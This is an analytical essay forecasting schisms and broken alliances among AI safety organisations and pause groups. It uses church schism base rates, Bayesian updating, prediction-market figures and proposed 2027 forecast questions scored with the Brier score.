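Individual departures are close to certain in any year. Fortune (2025) reports figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire showing that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%. Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by July 2026, and at rates like these a company that size loses hundreds of people a year, most of them for ordinary reasons. People also leave camps without changing jobs. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, the writer who shared Max Tegmark's essay on the Effective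 Altruism Forum no longer really identified as an effective altruist, because most of the movement's money and influence seemed to favour racing.

The end of an alliance is the hardest of these events to forecast, because nobody keeps a list of alliances. An informal one has no founding date and can lapse without an announcement. Even a public break can be hard to classify. When PauseAI disowned the leadership of PauseAI US, the two were already legally separate, so a forecaster could record the break as a split or as the end of an alliance.

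### The base rate and how to update it

The Protestant denominations in Sutton and Chaves's data split at an average rate of about 0.7% a year. The gamma-Poisson rule combines a starting figure like this with new evidence. It treats splits as random events that happen at a steady but unknown rate, and it describes beliefs about that rate with a gamma distribution, a curve that covers only positive numbers. The calculation itself is short:

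posterior rate = (a + k) / (b + T)

Here *k* is the number of splits observed among AI organisations, and *T* is the number of organisation-years observed, so ten groups watched for six years give *T* = 60. The prior is the estimate before looking at the AI cases, and its two parameters, *a* and *b*, act as an imaginary earlier record of *a* splits in *b* organisation-years. The posterior rate is the estimate after combining that record with the observed one.

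The church average is one schism every 137.6 years, so setting a = 1 and b = 137 gives a prior rate of 0.73% a year. Suppose AI organisations had 5 splits in 60 organisation-years (these figures are invented). The posterior rate would then be (1 + 5) / (137 + 60), or about 3% a year.

A forecaster who thinks churches are a poor guide to AI organisations can make the prior a tenth as strong, with a = 0.1 and b = 13.7. The prior rate is still 0.73%, but the AI cases count for more, and the posterior rate is 5.1 / 73.7, or about 7%. A forecaster could instead use the whole church record at full strength, with a = 68 schisms and b = 9,358 years. Five splits in 60 years would then raise the rate only from 0.73% to 0.78%.

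No formula determines how strong the prior should be. It depends on how closely AI organisations resemble denominations, and they differ enough that the weaker prior seems more sensible. But using it makes the estimate depend heavily on five events. The 95% range around the 7% figure is about 2% to 14%.

A small yearly split rate adds up across many groups. If each of n groups splits independently at a rate of r a year, the chance of at least one split in a year is 1 − e^(−nr). For ten groups, that is about 50% at a rate of 7% and about 26% at a rate of 3%.

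### The real count

There have been two clear splits since 2021, which produced Anthropic and Stop AI, and two doubtful ones, which involved Safe Superintelligence and PauseAI US. The number of organisation-years is harder to settle because it depends on which organisations are included.

Fourteen well-known organisations make a reasonable starting sample. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving have existed for nearly all of the six years since January 2021. The Center for AI Safety and Epoch AI add about four and a half years each; PauseAI adds about three and a half; PauseAI US, ControlAI and the evaluation group METR add about three each; and Stop AI and Safe Superintelligence add about two and a half each. The total is roughly 62 organisation-years.

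| Splits counted | Organisation-years | Rate with a = 1, b = 137 | Rate with a = 0.1, b = 13.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (invented) | 60 | 3.0% | 6.9% |
| 2 clear | 62 | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| 2 clear, 2 doubtful | 62 | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| 2 clear, 2 doubtful, with 100 quieter groups added | 362 | 1.0% | 1.1% |

The estimates based on 62 organisation-years are probably too high, since some of the fourteen organisations are well known partly because they split. Few people would have heard of Stop AI if its founders had stayed in PauseAI. The total should also include the dozens of research groups, university clubs and small policy shops that have never made the news. The last row adds 100 such organisations, assuming that they are three years old on average and that none has split. The estimate then falls to about 1%, close to the church average, and the strength of the prior hardly matters.

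The starting date adds to the bias. OpenAI announced in December 2020 that Anthropic's founders were leaving, so a count that begins in 2021 starts with the most famous split. Going back to 2016 adds about 25 organisation-years for OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, with no known split, which lowers the 5.4% figure to 4.1%.

The count is also somewhat biased in the other direction, because nobody writes about it when three people leave a university club and start another. Some of the 100 quiet groups may therefore have split unnoticed. A fair count would follow every organisation on a list drawn up before anyone looked at what happened to them, such as the grant recipients of 2021, but nobody appears to have done this.

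Overlooking quiet groups matters much less for a forecast about the whole movement, because including them would add years to the count but no splits. Four splits in six years gives about a 49% chance of at least one in the next year, and counting only the two clear splits gives 28%. These figures assume the movement stays the same size, although it has been growing. By coincidence, the 178 Protestant denominations together also split at a rate of four every six years, and in most years they had no schism.

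### Which conditions should change the estimate

An average includes both calm and quarrelsome groups, so a forecast for a particular organisation should account for its circumstances. The adjustments below come from two very different kinds of evidence.

| Condition | Evidence | Adjustment to the yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recent founding or merger | Church statistics, clear for foundings but weak for mergers | A group founded two years ago has about twice the rate of one founded ten years ago |
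| Size | Church statistics | Up by about 35% for each doubling |
| Tolerance of dissent | Church statistics, using membership of a liberal federation as a stand-in | Down by up to 70% |
| A new common rule | Case histories | Up by perhaps half |
| Members who feel unheard | Theory, a survey of Anglican officials, a few AI cases | Up by perhaps half |
| Money for a rival | A few AI cases | Up by perhaps half, mainly for labs |

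The last three adjustments are guesses. They are small because they rest on the cases people remember, and nobody has counted the new rules that caused no trouble. Political parties offer more examples. LSE's *Factions and fissions in the aftermath of the 2013 elections* (2013) describes how a minority faction led by Gianfranco Fini left Silvio Berlusconi's party in July 2010, after the leadership imposed sanctions on it. In Italy, France and Germany, a faction's decision to leave has also depended on the offices, policy and votes it could expect, and splits were less likely when leaders sought consensus. This fits the conditions about unheard members and money for a rival, though a breakaway AI group would gain donor-funded salaries rather than seats.

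Forecasters can easily count the same effect twice. Nearly every AI organisation is young, so a rate estimated from AI organisations already includes the effect of youth, and only a group younger than the others warrants a further increase. A group that grows quickly will also often write new rules, which will make some members feel ignored, so multiplying the adjustments for growth, new rules and ignored members counts one development three times.

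If an organisation is twice the typical size and has just adopted a binding code, the forecast chance of a split is 2.5% × 1.35 × 1.5, or about 5% a year, from a starting rate of 2.5%. From a starting rate of 1%, it is about 2% a year. The choice between these starting rates therefore changes the forecast more than the two conditions combined.

Sutton and Chaves would also lower the rate after a recent schism. The AI cases don't support this, since OpenAI and PauseAI each had a second break, or something close to one, within four years of the first. Four cases are too few to refute a finding based on a century of church records, but they are a reason to leave this adjustment out.

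### Legal and illegal protest

The quarrel over breaking the law has already split PauseAI once, and the stakes for individual protesters have risen since. In August 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026), Wynd Kaufmyn became the first person to go to jail for an anti-AI protest, after locking OpenAI's doors. (Guido Reichstadter had at least seen the inside of one. Goldman reports that the San Francisco County Jail booked him the previous December for allegedly violating a judge's order to keep away from OpenAI.)

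PauseAI's rule against illegal protest is no longer new, and the people who most objected to it have left. A second split over the rule would need a new group of volunteers who joined for lawful protest and lost patience with it, which growth makes more likely. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, attendance at the British group's protests has doubled about every seven months. If membership grew that quickly, it would more than triple in a year, and the size effect found in churches would raise the rate of schism by about two-thirds. But membership may grow more slowly than attendance, because many people who attend a march never join a group.

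Stop AI may be more likely to split next. It is small and young, and it replaced its leaders after a fight over its message. Its members accept arrest, so they still have to agree on how far their protests should go.

### Paced development and a ban

Supporters of pacing and supporters of a ban mostly belong to different organisations already, so the next split will likely be the end of an alliance. Effective altruism (EA) is the closest thing they have to a shared organisation. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Holly Elmore predicts that "if it survives at all, EA will eventually split" into a part that supports the AI industry and a part that opposes it and mostly does advocacy.

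Her account of leaving fits the condition about unheard members. She had organised for effective altruism for a decade, but mostly stopped posting on its forum after the moderators reprimanded her, and concluded that she could not make her case there. This also complicates the forecast, because angry posts show that people still think it worth complaining, so a forum that goes quiet may be closer to losing members than a noisy one.

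One commenter attributed the disagreement to a few uncertain estimates, much as *Plan 1 and Plan 2* did, but Elmore replied that it is more fundamental. Evidence could bring the two sides closer if the commenter is right, but it would change little if Elmore is.

The side that works with the labs has had more money. Elmore put the yearly budget of PauseAI US at $440,000 and hoped to raise $1 million for 2026. A large gift would make it easier for pause advocates to do without effective altruism's other institutions.

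### Safety staff at listed and fast-growing labs

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 created what Pho calls "a whole new crop of paper millionaires". Until they can sell their shares, leaving may feel risky. Companies commonly bar insiders from selling for about 180 days after a listing, and if Anthropic applied that period to all its staff, they could sell from mid-May 2027. Discontented employees could then afford to leave, and a few of the richest could fund a rival themselves, whereas Anthropic's founders needed outside investors.

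The size of the labs also points to a split, as does the dropped safety pledge if staff still resent it. But a researcher who dislikes one lab can join another. Fortune's 2025 figures showed that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI, and the ratio for DeepMind was nearly eleven to one. Someone who thinks Anthropic is too reckless has a less obvious alternative.

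Employees at a listed company could also revolt because they want to go faster. If managers slowed down for safety and the share price fell, these employees might be the angriest. They too could start a rival, but that would probably be a change of camp, like Mechanize, rather than a split.

### Existing forecasts and how well experts do

Few people have forecast splits in this movement, and most of their forecasts would be hard to score. Elmore's forecast has no date and no test for what counts as a split. If effective altruism still exists in 2035 and its members are still arguing, she could say the split is coming, and her critics could say she was wrong.

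Users of the prediction site Manifold have bet play money on some more precise questions. One of them, *Will effective altruism splinter in 2024?*, was whether believers in the movement's founding values would start a new movement by the end of that year. The new movement needed a different name, a focus on charitable giving and at least 100 self-described members. It also had to disavow both Eliezer Yudkowsky's statement on nuclear weapons and longtermism, the view that gives great weight to people not yet born. These criteria are clear but narrow. They would have excluded a group of pause advocates who broke away because they feared extinction, even though that split would have been more important.

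In May 2025, a page for another market, Manifold's *Which Anthropic co-founders will still be at Anthropic by November 2025?*, showed a 51% chance of a major conflict like OpenAI's over Anthropic's corporate structure before 2030. Spread evenly over the remaining four and a half years, that is about 14% a year, well above every split rate in the table. The rates are compatible because a major conflict can happen without a split, as in 2023, when nobody founded a rival during the fight at OpenAI.

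A third market concerns funding for a rival. In April 2025, traders put a 71% chance on mass-movement political activism for AI regulation (such as PauseAI) getting $10 million or more from effective altruist funders before 2030. The market was small, so a few traders could have moved the price a long way.

No study appears to score experts' forecasts of splits in social movements. The closest research is on political parties. Ceron (2015), in *The Politics of Fission*, models the bargaining between party leaders and minority factions, and tests the model on the size and policy positions of factions in Italian parties from 1946 to 2011. Explaining past splits is easier than predicting new ones, because the researcher already knows which parties broke up. A harder test is to apply a model to splits not used to build it, and political scientists have tried this with some recent cases in Italy.

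In the LSE article of July 2013, Ceron also assessed whether Italy's Democratic Party might split. A left-wing faction left in 2017, and Matteo Renzi left with another group in 2019. Someone who in 2013 had predicted a split without giving a date would have looked wrong for more than three years, until the first of these departures.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported that simple statistical rules predicted more accurately than the 284 experts whose political predictions he had collected over about two decades. Experts tend to know a vivid story about why the current case is different. People who know the AI risk movement well will know many such stories, which is a good reason to start from a base rate and adjust it only a little.

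### Four questions for 2027

Sutton and Chaves could easily tell whether a breakaway church claimed the same cause, because every breakaway in their data stayed in its denominational family, such as Methodist or Lutheran. AI organisations have no such labels, so a forecaster has to define in each question what counts as claiming the same cause.

1. Will a faction leave a protest group? The answer is yes if at least two staff members, leaders or local organisers of PauseAI, PauseAI US or Stop AI leave the same group within 60 days of each other in 2027, by choice or not, and by 31 March 2028 are working together in another organisation that campaigns for a pause or a ban. A statement from either side or a news report that names them is enough evidence.

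2. Will a faction leave a frontier lab? The answer is yes if at least three employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic leave the same lab within 90 days of each other in 2027, and by 30 June 2028 announce an organisation they founded together whose stated main purpose is to make advanced AI safe.

3. Will supporters of a ban campaign against a pacing bill? This question applies only if a committee or either chamber of the US Congress votes in 2027 on a bill that would make labs wait before using a new model to develop the next. The answer is yes if at least two of the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI US, ControlAI and MIRI publicly urge members to vote against it beforehand. If there is no vote by 31 December 2027, the question is void.

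4. Will individuals leave Anthropic over safety without founding a rival? The answer is yes if at least three employees who leave in 2027 say publicly that year, under their own names, that the company's approach to safety was a reason, and no two of them have founded an organisation together by 30 June 2028.

It helps to check criteria like these against past cases. Two people founded Stop AI, so requiring at least three people in the question about protest groups would have excluded the clearest split in the record. Requiring people who leave a lab to complain in public would have excluded Anthropic, because OpenAI described that departure as friendly. Without that requirement, an amicable start-up could count, which makes a yes more likely.

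The updating rule gives a starting point for two of the questions. The three protest groups have a combined total of about nine organisation-years and one qualifying split. With the weaker prior, that gives each group a 4.8% chance of splitting per year, and about a 14% chance that at least one of the three will split. The three labs have 18 organisation-years and one qualifying split, which gives about 10%. Growth and a few internal quarrels raise the protest groups' forecast slightly, to 15%. The labs' forecast rises to 20% because money is available and friendly start-ups count.

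The other two forecasts have no base rate. PauseAI backed the much milder SB 1047, so a 10% chance of open opposition to a pacing bill seems high enough. Public resignations over safety are common enough, and Anthropic large enough, that 60% seems reasonable for the question about individuals.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened. For one question it is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

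| Question | Forecast | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faction leaves a protest group | 15% | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Faction leaves a lab | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Ban supporters oppose a pacing bill | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Individuals leave Anthropic over safety | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

If only the last event happens, the average score is about 0.06. If a faction also leaves a lab, it rises to 0.21, which is not much better than answering 50% every time. With only four questions, a single surprise can give a careful forecaster a bad score.

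The score rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is smallest when f equals p, so exaggerating to sound decisive makes the expected score worse.

The Brier score barely separates good forecasts of rare events from lazy ones. Suppose each organisation has a 5% chance of splitting in a year. Someone who correctly says 5% every time can expect a score of 0.0475, and someone who always says "never" can expect 0.05. Telling them apart would take a great many forecasts. The practical remedy is to ask the same question about every organisation on a fixed list each year, and to compare each forecaster with someone who always gives the base rate.

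A year without a split in any of the fourteen organisations would lower the estimated rate from 5.4% to 4.6%, while a year with one split would raise it to 5.7%. Five years without a split would lower the original estimate to about 2.8%.
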